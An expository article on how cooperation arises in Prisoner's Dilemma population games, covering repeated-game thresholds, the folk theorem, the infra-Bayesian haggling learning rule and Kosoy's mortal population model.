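# Cooperation in population games where players see their opponents' histories

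## The game, the population and what players can see

In a population game, a very large population plays a game in rounds, and each member meets a new, randomly chosen partner every round. Economists use such games to study trade among strangers, from medieval merchants to sellers on eBay. Learning theorists use them to study whether players who must learn as they play reach the outcomes that game theory predicts. Much of the work is about why people who meet only once would cooperate, since they cannot punish each other for cheating as people who deal with each other repeatedly can. They need some other incentive, and the possible incentives depend heavily on how much each can find out about the other beforehand.

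### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts. The story matters less than the payoffs, given here for the player whose choice stands on the left:

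| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1+g | 0 |

Here g is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperative partner, and l is what a player loses by cooperating with a partner who defects. Both are positive, so defecting yields more whatever the partner does. We also require g to be less than l+1, so that the two payoffs in a round where only one player defects, 1+g and −l, add up to less than the 2 that mutual cooperation yields. Without this condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

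Any Prisoner's Dilemma that meets this condition can be put in the form by subtracting the mutual-defection payoff from every payoff, then dividing by the difference between the mutual-cooperation and mutual-defection payoffs. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used this conversion to pool experiments with quite different money payoffs, and found no sign that the rescaling itself affected how people played.

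Three examples are enough for comparing results. Example A has g=1 and l=1, which corresponds to the payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 with 1 subtracted from each. In this game, each player can give up 1 to give the other 2. Example B has g=0.5 and l=2, so a lone cooperator loses a lot and a lone defector gains little. Example C has g=1 and l=0.5, the values we get by converting the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments.

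The difference between B and C matters a great deal once players can see something of each other's past. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, call a game offensive if defecting gains more against a cooperator (g greater than l) and defensive if it gains more against a defector (g less than l). If a player expects the partner to cooperate with probability q, defecting earns qg + (1−q)l more than cooperating. In B, which is defensive, this gain is 2 − 1.5q, so defecting is most tempting when the partner will probably defect. In C, which is offensive, the gain is 0.5 + 0.5q, so defecting is most tempting when the partner will probably cooperate. In A, the gain is 1 whatever the player expects, because g = l. Heller and Mohlin call this borderline case "knife-edge". A theorem about offensive games or about defensive games therefore need not cover A, even though its payoffs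 are the most familiar.

In game theory, a best reply is a choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, or of whole strategies, in which everyone plays a best reply to everyone else, so nobody gains by being the only one to change. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best reply whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

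An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players get 0 when they could both get 1. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one player exploits the other, so Pareto optimality alone is a fairly weak requirement. Mutual cooperation is also better for both players than mutual defection and has the highest total payoff.

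### What fixed partners can do

When the same two players meet round after round, they weigh later payoffs against present ones using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff in the round after that counts δ² times as much, and so on. A δ near 1 describes a patient player. δ can instead stand for the probability that there will be a next round, and the arithmetic hardly changes. Either way, the players must not know in advance which round is the last. If both knew that round 100 was the last, they would defect in it. Nothing they did in round 99 could then affect what came after, so they would defect there too, and by the same reasoning they would defect in every earlier round.

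Two common strategies are tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Tit-for-tat, which won both of Axelrod's original tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever.

Grim trigger sustains cooperation only if the players are patient enough. In example A, if both play grim trigger, each earns 1 in every round, which is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ). A player who defects gets 2 at once and 0 from then on, because the partner never cooperates again and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect. Cooperating is therefore a best reply if 1/(1−δ) is at least 2, which means that δ must be at least 1/2. Cooperating is worth about 1.67 when δ = 0.4 and 10 when δ = 0.9, compared with 2 for defecting in either case. The threat is also credible, because once both players defect forever, each is playing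 a best reply to the other. For general payoffs, the same calculation gives δ ≥ g/(1+g), which does not depend on l.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example with the same threshold. In both that example and example A, defection in every round is the only equilibrium below 1/2, and many others appear at 1/2.

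Grim trigger is harsh on a player who is still finding out how the partner behaves. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), an essay on learning agents, points out that one experimental defection at the start ends mutual cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat forgives, so a player can defect once, sit through one round of retaliation and then return to mutual cooperation. The retaliation lowers that player's payoff by 1+l one round after the defection, so tit-for-tat needs δ to be at least g/(1+l) as well as at least g/(1+g). In C, this raises the minimum δ from 1/2 to 2/3.

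Grim trigger is one application of a more general result, the folk theorem. In Fudenberg and Maskin's statement, any individually rational outcome can arise as a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if the players discount the future little enough. An outcome is individually rational if each player gets more than their floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is 0, because a player who always defects never gets less. To prove the theorem, suppose the players follow an agreed pattern, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to the floor forever after. A sufficiently patient player would lose more from this punishment than they could gain by deviating. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that the theorem holds for two players under a stricter standard, which requires that carrying out the punishment be in the punisher's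 own interest.

### Why the folk theorem permits cooperation without predicting it

The problem with the theorem is that it allows so many outcomes. Suppose one player in example A always cooperates while the other defects in every third round. The first averages 1/3 per round and the second 4/3. Both averages are above 0, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this arrangement as an equilibrium. They can also sustain mutual cooperation in all rounds, in half of them or in one in ten, and permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium however patient they are. Fudenberg and Maskin themselves complained in 1993 that "the theory does not make sharp predictions", as quoted by Dal Bó and Fréchette in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

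A player who would like to cooperate also has a reason to hesitate, namely doubt about which equilibrium the partner has in mind. A common simplification is to suppose that the partner plays either grim trigger or permanent defection, with even odds. Grim trigger then earns 1/(1−δ) half the time and −l the other half, while permanent defection earns 1+g half the time and otherwise nothing. Grim trigger comes out ahead only if δ is above (g+l)/(1+g+l). The loss l, which played no part in the first calculation, now matters a lot:

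| Example | g | l | Type | δ needed for grim trigger | δ needed for tit-for-tat | δ needed for grim trigger at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | border | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | defensive | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | offensive | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

B asks for the least patience when the partner's strategy is certain and for the most when it is in doubt.

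Experiments with fixed partners fit this picture reasonably well. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation declines to low levels as people gain experience when it cannot be an equilibrium. When it can be one, people still don't always cooperate. Their later survey pools 15 papers with 2,415 participants. For a game with g and l both 0.5, it estimates that experienced players cooperate in the first round about 20% of the time when the chance of another round is 0.105, 50% when it is 0.5 and 81% when it is 0.895. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in that game once the chance reaches 1/3, yet at 0.5 about half of first-round choices are still defections.

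Doubt about the partner probably does not explain all of this. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer that they knew was following grim trigger, with payoffs that convert to g=1 and l=1/3. The best policy is then to cooperate throughout if the chance of another round is above 1/2, and otherwise to defect throughout. Among students in the laboratory, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when that chance was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7, so they clearly responded to it. But across three groups of participants, only 1% to 3% followed the best policy without a mistake.

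The theorem is even less informative for players who have to learn. A player can guarantee itself the floor of 0 by defecting forever, without knowing anything about its partner, so showing that a learner gets at least its floor shows very little about whether it has learned to deal with other players. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, an Alignment Forum post on learning agents, gives this as the reason for studying a population instead of fixed partners.

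### Strangers, and what one can see of them

When players in a very large population are paired at random each round, two players practically never meet twice, and grim trigger no longer deters defection. A defector in example A still gets 2 from a cooperative partner, but the next partner is someone else who doesn't know about the defection, so the 0s that followed the 2 disappear. Among cooperators who know nothing of each other's past, a defector gets 2 in every round while they get 1, so defecting is better however patient the players are.

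Heller and Mohlin describe the situation through two traders. Alice has to trade with Bob, a stranger she will probably never meet again, and going to court costs too much. She can ask around and may hear how Bob behaved in a couple of earlier deals, but she also has to consider that her future partners may hear how she treated him. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, argues that an effectively infinite population has only two broad ways to support cooperation: either some players stay together, or they get information about their current partner's history. When partners change every round, only the second is possible.

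That information can be thin or rich. Suppose that last round Bob defected on Carol, who had cooperated with him, and that he did it because he had seen Carol cheat somebody the round before. Depending on the setting, Alice may see:

- Nothing about Bob. She has only her own past rounds to go on, which tell her something about the crowd and nothing about him in particular.
- A few of his past actions. In Heller and Mohlin's main model she sees a small random sample of his earlier moves. She may come across the defection, but with no hint of the reason for it. Economists call this first-order information.
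- Both sides' past actions. Now she sees that Bob defected while Carol cooperated. Bob looks like a plain cheat, because Carol's own offence is out of view.
- A lifelong record, a summary of Bob's past that follows him from partner to partner, like a seller's rating on a website. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, compare records that depend on a player's own actions alone with records that depend on the actions of both players in a match. A still richer kind also takes in the partner's record at the time, and such a record could mark Bob's defection as a deserved punishment.
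- His full internal state, meaning everything he has done and observed, or the program that chooses his moves. If Alice knows his policy, the rule by which he turns experience into action, then his complete history is enough for her to work out what he will do now. With the thinner kinds of information she has to guess this from what he did before.

Seeing histories doesn't make Alice certain to meet Bob again, as a fixed partner would be. At most, it lets Bob's later partners treat him according to how he treated others. Those partners need their own reason to do so, and whether they benefit depends on how many others do the same. What, then, can replace fixed partners' ability to reward or punish each other in later rounds?

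## Two learners with a fixed partner: infra-Bayesian haggling

Fixed partners can keep cooperating when they are patient and each knows how the other will respond. Cooperation is harder for players who must learn this as they play, and nobody has a full theory of how even a single pair comes to cooperate. The essay *Infra-Bayesian haggling* proposes a learning rule for such pairs. Two players who follow it start by demanding as much as they can from each other, lower their demands when these fail, and often seem to settle on cooperation. The essay develops an idea of Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents and guided the writing. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index page lists the author by the forum name hannagabor and dates the essay 20 May 2024.

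The essay uses example A's payoffs without subtracting 1. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The essay also multiplies discounted totals by 1−δ to turn them into averages per round, so a player who gets 2 in every round has a payoff of 2 whatever the discount factor.

### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predict well. This works only if the truth is on the list, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Getting the truth onto the list is surprisingly hard when the learner is learning about another learner.

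Suppose Alice has a prior over the ways Bob might play, which gives her a probability before each round that he will cooperate. Bob can do the same calculation, and he cooperates when her probability is below 1/2 and defects otherwise. If Alice's prior included this rule, her forecasts would eventually become almost certain and correct. But her forecasts never favor the move Bob makes, so her prior can't include his rule. Adding the rule to her prior doesn't solve the problem, because her forecasts would change, and the new prior would leave out the rule that does the opposite of the new forecasts.

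This can go wrong even if Bob is not contrary. Finding the best reply to a list of possible opponents generally takes more calculation than any opponent on the list can do. So if Alice and Bob each reply optimally to their own list, each is likely to be missing from the other's.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the problem in 1993. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines a solution as a class of strategies with two properties. First, whichever strategies from the class the other players use, a player's beliefs must give positive probability to every outcome that then has positive probability. Second, some strategy that is optimal given those beliefs must belong to the class. Any Nash equilibrium gives a trivial solution, in which each player considers only the others' equilibrium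 strategies and so has nothing to learn.

Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the optimal replies. They use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can consult about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Bayesian players who know the repeated game they are playing, and whose beliefs range over this class, converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. A computer could approximate the oracle ever more closely, but the computation would not show how close the approximation was.

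The haggling essay objects that very many such oracles exist, that they give different answers, and that all the players have to use the same one. Convergence to equilibrium also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because permanent defection is an equilibrium too, and players who converge to it get only 1 each. Other recent work in this tradition has the same limit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews Kalai and Lehrer's convergence results and extends them to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict, which converge to a related kind of equilibrium. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) extends the results to language models, whose replies need to become optimal only in the long run, but its theorem also establishes only convergence to Nash equilibrium.

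### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, takes the opposite approach. According to the introduction to an interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (2021), it is meant for agents whose environment may lie outside everything they can consider. Such an agent's hypotheses specify some features of its partner's behaviour and leave the rest open, and the agent judges each hypothesis by the worst case it allows.

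For instance, Alice might suppose that Bob cooperates in every even-numbered round and assume nothing about the odd ones. Many possible Bobs fit this hypothesis, including some too complicated for her to describe. If she acts on it, she should always defect. She then gets 3 in even rounds and at least 1 in odd rounds, so she can secure an average payoff of 2 if the hypothesis is true. This average is the hypothesis's value. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true, but it usually has a lower value.

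The haggling essay works with a simple kind of infra-Bayesian hypothesis, the "sharp infra-RDP" (RDP is short for regular decision process). It consists of:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- for each state and each action of the learner, a list of the moves the partner may make;
- a rule that gives the next state from the current state, the learner's action and the partner's move.

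A single move that is not on the list falsifies the hypothesis. Leaving out probabilities makes falsification clear-cut, but it excludes a partner who defects at random, for example in one round out of a hundred. The general version replaces the list of moves with a set of probability distributions, and falsifying a hypothesis then takes a statistical test. The essay leaves that version for later work.

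Tit-for-tat needs only two states, one in which the partner is about to cooperate and one in which the partner is about to defect, and each allows only that move. The least restrictive hypothesis, written ⊤ ("top") in the essay, has one state that allows every move. Nothing can falsify ⊤, and every learner's set includes it, so a learner never runs out of hypotheses. Its value is 1, because defecting is the best policy when the partner may do anything.

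The hypotheses must also be resettable, meaning that the learner can get back to the starting state from any state. Trying out a wrong hypothesis then does no lasting damage to the learner's prospects under the others. Tit-for-tat is resettable because one act of cooperation makes the partner cooperate again, while grim trigger is not, since its defection is permanent.

The essay relies mainly on "password" hypotheses. Under one of these, the partner may do anything while the learner plays a particular sequence of moves, the password. After that, the partner follows a fixed pattern for as long as the learner keeps to its own part. If the learner departs from the password or the pattern, it has to start the password again. The pattern may be plain mutual cooperation or a longer loop, such as one in which the learner defects on a cooperating partner every second round. A patient player loses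 very little by playing the password. If the password is defect, cooperate, defect, and mutual cooperation follows, the worst payoffs during the password are 1, 0 and 1, and at δ = 0.99 the hypothesis still has a value of about 1.96.

Here are four hypotheses, with their values for a very patient learner:

| What the hypothesis fixes about the partner | Best policy under it | Value |
|---|---|---|
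| Cooperates whatever the learner does | Always defect | 3 |
| Once the learner has cooperated, keeps cooperating while the learner alternates between defecting and cooperating | Cooperate once, then alternate, starting with a defection | 2.5 |
| Once the learner has defected, keeps cooperating while the learner cooperates | Defect once, then always cooperate | 2 |
| Nothing (⊤) | Always defect | 1 |

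### The algorithm

Each learner has a finite set of hypotheses and a prior over them, and knows its own payoffs. It needn't know its partner's payoffs, and the two learners may have different priors and even different sets of hypotheses. Each then does the following:

1. Find the hypotheses that are consistent with everything seen so far.
2. Among these, find those with the highest value.
3. Choose one of them at random, with probabilities taken from the prior.
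4. Work out the best policy under the chosen hypothesis.
5. Follow that policy until some observation falsifies the hypothesis, then return to step 1.

This learner always commits to one of the most favourable surviving hypotheses, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would weigh all of them together. Algorithms of this type, called upper confidence bound algorithms, are common in machine learning. If the favourable hypothesis is right, the learner gets the high payoff, and if it is wrong, acting on it will either reveal the mistake or give a good payoff anyway. The essay describes the dependence on this type of algorithm as the biggest obstacle to calling the result natural, and expresses the hope of replacing it with some general condition on learners.

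### What the essay proves

Proposition 1 of the essay concerns one learner. If the partner's actual behaviour fits some hypothesis h in the learner's set, and the prior gives h a positive probability, then the learner's average payoff is at least the value of h in the limit as δ approaches 1.

The proof starts from the fact that no observation can falsify h, because h is true. So h is available every time the learner returns to step 1, and the learner never picks a hypothesis with a lower value. The learner may act on false hypotheses for a long time, but their values are all at least as high as h's.

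The last step is to show that a false hypothesis can't lower Alice's payoff much while it survives. Suppose Alice acts on a hypothesis with a value of 2.5. Over four rounds she averages only 1.5 and returns to the state she started from. The hypothesis allows all the moves Bob made in those rounds, so it also allows him to repeat them forever. Alice's policy depends only on the current state, so she would respond the same way each time. Her worst case would then be 1.5, which contradicts the value of 2.5. So Alice must average about as much as the value over every such cycle, give or take what she loses in getting back to the starting state. Only rounds outside the cycles and rounds in which a hypothesis fails can be really bad, and there are few of these because each hypothesis has few states.

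If there are |H| hypotheses with at most N states each, and R is the gap between the best and worst payoffs, the essay's bound is

average payoff ≥ V(h) − (1−δ) · 3|H|N²R,

where V(h) is the value of h. The loss disappears as δ approaches 1, but this can take extreme patience. With 100 hypotheses of at most ten states each, and R = 3 as in example A, the product 3|H|N²R is 90,000. To be sure of losing no more than 0.1, the learner would need 1−δ to be about one in 900,000. This is an upper bound, and actual losses may be much smaller.

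A second proposition covers the infinite set of all sharp hypotheses. The learner considers more of them the closer δ is to 1, so each δ requires a separate policy. The essay leaves open whether a single policy could add hypotheses over time.

The payoff that Proposition 1 guarantees depends on the partner. Against tit-for-tat, a learner with tit-for-tat in its hypothesis set eventually averages at least 2, even though it starts by defecting. No resettable hypothesis fully describes grim trigger, and against that partner the learner's opening defection leaves it with 1, whereas steady cooperation would have given it 2. When the partner is a second haggling learner, the only hypothesis sure to be true is ⊤, so the proposition guarantees each learner only the floor, which is 1 on this scale. The essay does not prove that two such learners will cooperate.

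### Two learners lower their demands

A small case shows how cooperation could come about. Suppose two identical learners have only the four hypotheses in the table above. Both start with the one worth 3, so both defect, expecting the other to cooperate:

| Round | Value of the hypothesis in use | Both play | Each expects the other to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Defect | Cooperate | Falsified |
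| 2 | 2.5 | Cooperate | Do anything | Survives |
| 3 | 2.5 | Defect | Cooperate | Falsified |
| 4 | 2 | Defect | Do anything | Survives |
| 5 and after | 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Survives for good |

From round 5 on, both get 2 in every round. (A learner tracks every hypothesis from round 1, including those it isn't acting on. The defection in round 1 had already served as the password of the hypothesis worth 2, but the defection in round 3 broke the pattern, so both had to enter the password again in round 4.)

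But this depends on timing. Suppose the second learner's cooperative hypothesis has a password of three defections instead of one. Cooperating in round 2 put this learner back at the start of the password, so it has to defect in rounds 3, 4 and 5 to enter it. In round 5, the first learner cooperates while the second is still defecting. This falsifies the first learner's hypothesis and leaves it with only ⊤, so it defects in round 6, when the second learner begins to cooperate. That defection falsifies the second learner's hypothesis too, and both defect forever. If the first learner had also had a hypothesis in which the password is a single act of cooperation, it would have cooperated in round 6, and both would have kept cooperating from then on.

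Realistic learners would have far more hypotheses, with values spread over the range from 3 down to 1. The essay calls the value of the hypothesis a learner is currently acting on its demand. Both learners can keep their demands only if some pattern of play gives each at least what it demands. When one learner demands x, with x between 2 and 3, the other can get at most 6 − 2x. If both demand 2.4, no pattern works, because giving one learner 2.4 leaves at most 1.2 for the other. Equal demands are compatible only at 2 or below, where 2 is the payoff from steady cooperation.

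The final demands depend on the learners' priors. If the learners are similar, they lower their demands at about the same rate and plausibly settle at or near mutual cooperation. If one has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, it exhausts them sooner and reaches modest demands first, so the other gets the better deal. For example, the more modest learner might settle for 1.6 while the other gets 2.2, with the first always cooperating and the second defecting in one round out of five. This outcome is still Pareto-optimal, but unfair.

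A large difference between the priors is more dangerous. The learner with few ambitious hypotheses may lower its demand to 1 while its partner is still demanding a lot. It could then accept a pattern that gives it 1 and its partner 2.5. According to the essay, this learner is more likely to end up with ⊤, a very simple hypothesis that can't be falsified. It then defects in every round, so its partner's demands all fail and both finish with 1.

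### What remains conjecture

The essay conjectures that the learners will find the Pareto-optimal outcome in games that have only one. An example is the stag hunt, in which hunters do best by catching a stag together, but anyone who tries alone gets nothing, which is worse than catching a rabbit. The conjecture requires that every prior keep at least a fixed share α of its probability on password hypotheses, however large the set becomes, and that the passwords vary enough in length. The probability that the learners reach the best outcome should then approach 1 as the maximum number of states, N, grows.

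A counting argument supports this. A hypothesis usually survives for about N rounds, so a learner starts on a new password roughly every N/α rounds. The learners' relative timing drifts like a random walk, and they settle if they happen to finish their passwords at the same moment. Two learners have about (N/α)² combinations of timing and roughly 2^N passwords to try. With α = 0.1 and N = 10, there are 10,000 combinations and only about 1,000 passwords, so the learners may well run out of passwords before they settle. With N = 20, there are 40,000 combinations and about a million passwords. The count treats the timings as random, which is plausible, but a proof would have to establish it.

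The Prisoner's Dilemma has more than one Pareto-optimal outcome, so this conjecture does not cover it. In that game, two learners must also have matching loops and be at the same point in them, and by the time their demands become compatible they may have used up the passwords they need. The essay suggests loosening the password hypotheses to tolerate small deviations. For two-player games in general, it conjectures only that play will settle into a pattern where either the outcome is close to Pareto-optimal, or one player gets no more than it could guarantee itself alone and the other plays a best reply. Permanent mutual defection, the worst result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, fits the second description, so the conjecture would not rule it out even if true.

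With three players, haggling can fail even when the players lower their demands at similar rates. In one of the essay's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If their requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3), everyone gets what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing, whatever Charlie asked for. Any other requests give everyone nothing. All three begin by asking for 3. If they come down at similar rates, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there, so the payoffs are (2, 2, 0). All three would have done better with (3, 3, 1), but Charlie would have had to come down to 1 while Alice and Bob were still asking for 3.

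A Pareto-optimal result can also give every player a lower expected payoff than another possible result. In another example, each of three players picks one of the others. If two players pick each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two players pick each other, everyone gets 1/3. Haggling leads to two players picking each other. No player can then do better without another doing worse, but if each player is equally likely to be left out, each expects only 5/18, which is less than the 1/3 they would get if no two picked each other.

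A haggling equilibrium is Kosoy's term for a state in which such haggling settles. The players form coalitions one after another. Each coalition can guarantee its members their payoffs, given what the earlier coalitions are doing, and no group within it could have guaranteed all its members more at that point. In the example with Charlie, (2, 2, 0) qualifies, with Alice and Bob as the first coalition. But (3, 3, 1) also qualifies, as a coalition of all three, since no smaller group can guarantee all its members more. The definition therefore permits the good outcome, but the order in which the players lower their demands leads them away from it. Every two-player game has a Pareto-optimal haggling equilibrium, but Kosoy doesn't know whether this holds for games with more players.

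In a later review of the essay, Kosoy judged it a potentially important step towards a theory of how agents interact, but acknowledged that the review was hardly impartial. The idea is attractive because a typical haggling equilibrium between two players is Pareto-optimal, whereas the folk theorem allows a wide range of outcomes. But Kosoy also said that the argument for convergence is quite informal and that there is not yet even a rigorous conjecture. The essay's own conjectures don't define "varying enough" or "close to" Pareto-optimal. Kosoy sees two ways to finish the work. Theorists could adopt convergence to haggling equilibrium as a separate requirement and look for efficient algorithms that meet it, or they could show that it follows from requirements that make sense for a single agent.

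The idea also resembles older work on aspiration-based algorithms, such as that of Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich from 2013, which Kosoy's review mentions. A learner of this type has a target payoff. It tends to keep doing the same thing while its payoffs meet the target, and otherwise tries something else and adjusts the target. The haggling learners' falling demands are much like these targets. Haggling adds an account of where the demands come from, namely hypotheses about the partner, and with it the guarantee of Proposition 1.

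No one appears to have taken the theory much further. The LessWrong index, which runs to late December 2025, lists no follow-up on haggling. Its technical entries from that year include work on single-agent learning and on problems where the environment predicts what an agent will do. The 2025 and 2026 papers on Bayesian players described above study Nash equilibrium and its variants instead.

### Where lock-in happens

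Lock-in happens at step 5 of the algorithm, where a learner keeps its policy until an observation falsifies its hypothesis. Alice and Bob each observe only the other's moves. Once both have finished their passwords at the same time, each one's hypothesis is that the other will cooperate as long as they do. Both cooperate, so neither hypothesis is falsified. Neither learner returns to step 1, and they cooperate for as long as the game lasts.

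This works even if Alice and Bob don't trust each other or know each other's payoffs, but Alice has to face Bob again in the next round. If she met a stranger who was still demanding 3, the stranger's first defection would falsify her hypothesis and send her back to step 1, even though Bob had done nothing wrong.

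## New partners every round and no information about them

Vanessa Kosoy has also proposed a model in which players never meet the same partner twice and cannot see what a partner did before. Nobody cooperates in equilibrium, however patient the players are. Cooperation can be possible in small populations, because one player's defection can lead others to defect until someone defects against that player in turn, but a few players who always defect are enough to rule out cooperation there too.

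### A population as a distribution over histories

Kosoy's population is so large that one member makes no difference to it. After n rounds, each player has a history that lists their own move and their partner's move in every round. A distribution, μₙ, gives the share of the population with each possible history. Everyone follows the same policy π, which gives a probability of cooperating after each history. The next distribution, μₙ₊₁, comes from three steps:

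1. Draw two histories at random from μₙ, one for each player in a match.
2. Apply π to each history to get the two moves.
3. Add this pair of moves to the end of the first player's history.

Suppose the players toss a coin in the first round and afterwards copy their last partner's move. Half cooperate in round 1, so half have just seen cooperation and cooperate in round 2. The share of cooperators stays at one half forever, although individual players keep changing their moves.

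π is an equilibrium if no player can get a higher expected payoff by switching to another policy while everyone else keeps to π. A player who switches has a history of their own, but their partners' histories still come from the same μₙ, since one player cannot change the shares.

Tit-for-tat, which here means copying one's last partner, fails this test, because a lone player who always defects still gets 2 in every round of example A. Each victim defects on their next partner instead of the defector, sees that partner cooperate, and goes back to cooperating, while the new victim passes the defection on. Defections therefore move around the population without multiplying. After 1,000 rounds, the defector has started at most 1,000 of them, so at most one player in a thousand is about to defect in response if the population is a million, and the share is zero if the population is infinite.

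### Why only mutual defection survives

The same reasoning rules out every policy that ever cooperates. Let qₙ be the share of the population that cooperates in round n. A player's partner is a random draw, so the partner cooperates with probability qₙ whatever the player has done before. Defecting instead of cooperating then gains qₙg + (1−qₙ)l in that round. It costs nothing later, because future partners don't know about it and the later shares stay the same. Since everyone follows π, the deviant would also have cooperated with probability qₙ, and switching to permanent defection raises their discounted payoff by

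Σ δⁿ qₙ [qₙg + (1−qₙ)l].

The bracket is always at least the smaller of g and l, which is positive. The sum is therefore zero only if qₙ is zero in every round, so no policy under which anybody cooperates can be an equilibrium. Permanent defection is an equilibrium, because a player who deviated by cooperating would lose l each time.

This holds in examples A, B and C and for any discount factor. In other games, the population's average play in each round must be a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. In the stag hunt, for instance, everyone may hunt stag or everyone may hunt rabbits. The wide range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows for fixed partners is no longer possible, which rules out most opportunities for cooperation.

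### Players who die and are replaced

In the model so far, all players start together and have equal experience. They all learn about each other at the same time, so the behavior they are trying to learn keeps changing. In Kosoy's mortal population game, the population can settle down. After each round, every player dies with probability 1−γ, and a newborn with an empty history takes their place. Pairing does not depend on age. Players add up their payoffs without discounting, so γ, the chance of surviving to another round, acts as their discount factor.

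The age distribution settles first. In every round, a share 1−γ of the population is newborn and a fraction γ of each age group survives to be one round older, so the share with a history of length k settles at (1−γ)γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, 10% are newborn, 9% have played one round and 8.1% have played two. If the ages start out distributed differently, the difference from this distribution is multiplied by γ every round. With γ = 0.99, it halves about every 69 rounds.

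The histories themselves are harder to pin down, because they depend on how people play. A fixed point is a distribution of histories that the update rule leaves unchanged. Individuals still learn, age and die, but the share of players with each history stays the same. Schauder's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists. It applies to any continuous map from a compact convex set into itself, and the populations with the settled age distribution form such a set:

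- The set is convex, because mixing two populations with these ages gives another one with the same ages.
- It is compact, which here means roughly that no part of the population can drift off towards infinitely long histories. The fixed ages prevent this, since very old players are always rare.
- The update rule is continuous, so a small change in the population makes only a small change in the next round. A policy may treat two long histories quite differently even if they match for hundreds of rounds, but few players have histories that long.

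At a fixed point, the same share of the population cooperates in every round, so a player's partners behave like repeated draws from one unchanging distribution, which is about the easiest thing to learn. If players use a policy that converges to the best reply against any such sequence, then as γ approaches 1, almost everyone lives long enough to have learned, and the population's average play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. Very simple policies converge in this way, such as best replying as if the next partner will repeat the move of a randomly chosen past partner. So does a Bayesian whose prior covers all unchanging distributions. The grain-of-truth problem is much milder here than with a fixed partner, at least at the fixed point, because the truth is simple enough for a prior to include.

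The limit matters because young players still make mistakes. Suppose everyone cooperates for their first ten rounds while learning, then defects for the rest of their lives. The cooperative share is then 1−γ¹⁰, which is 65% when γ = 0.9, 9.6% when γ = 0.99 and 1% when γ = 0.999. In example A the average payoff equals this share, so it falls as players live longer and learn more.

Schauder's theorem establishes that a fixed point exists, but not that a population will reach one. Kosoy left open whether populations that start near a fixed point return to it, and whether they reach one from almost any starting point. It is also open whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a fixed point, and whether stricter versions of equilibrium correspond to fixed points with special properties. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case, because learners who know their payoffs have a reason to defect whatever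 the rest of the population is doing. Kosoy also argues that suitable learners will converge in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as rock-paper-scissors, because each can learn to get at least the highest payoff they can guarantee against any opponent. In evolutionary models of rock-paper-scissors, where successful strategies spread by reproduction, the population may cycle forever.

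### The economists' version

In 1993, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published a very similar model, steady-state learning, in which players live for a fixed number of rounds. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) instead uses random lifetimes with survival probability γ, which makes the model even closer to Kosoy's. The population's state is again the share of players with each history, and a steady state is a fixed point of the update rule.

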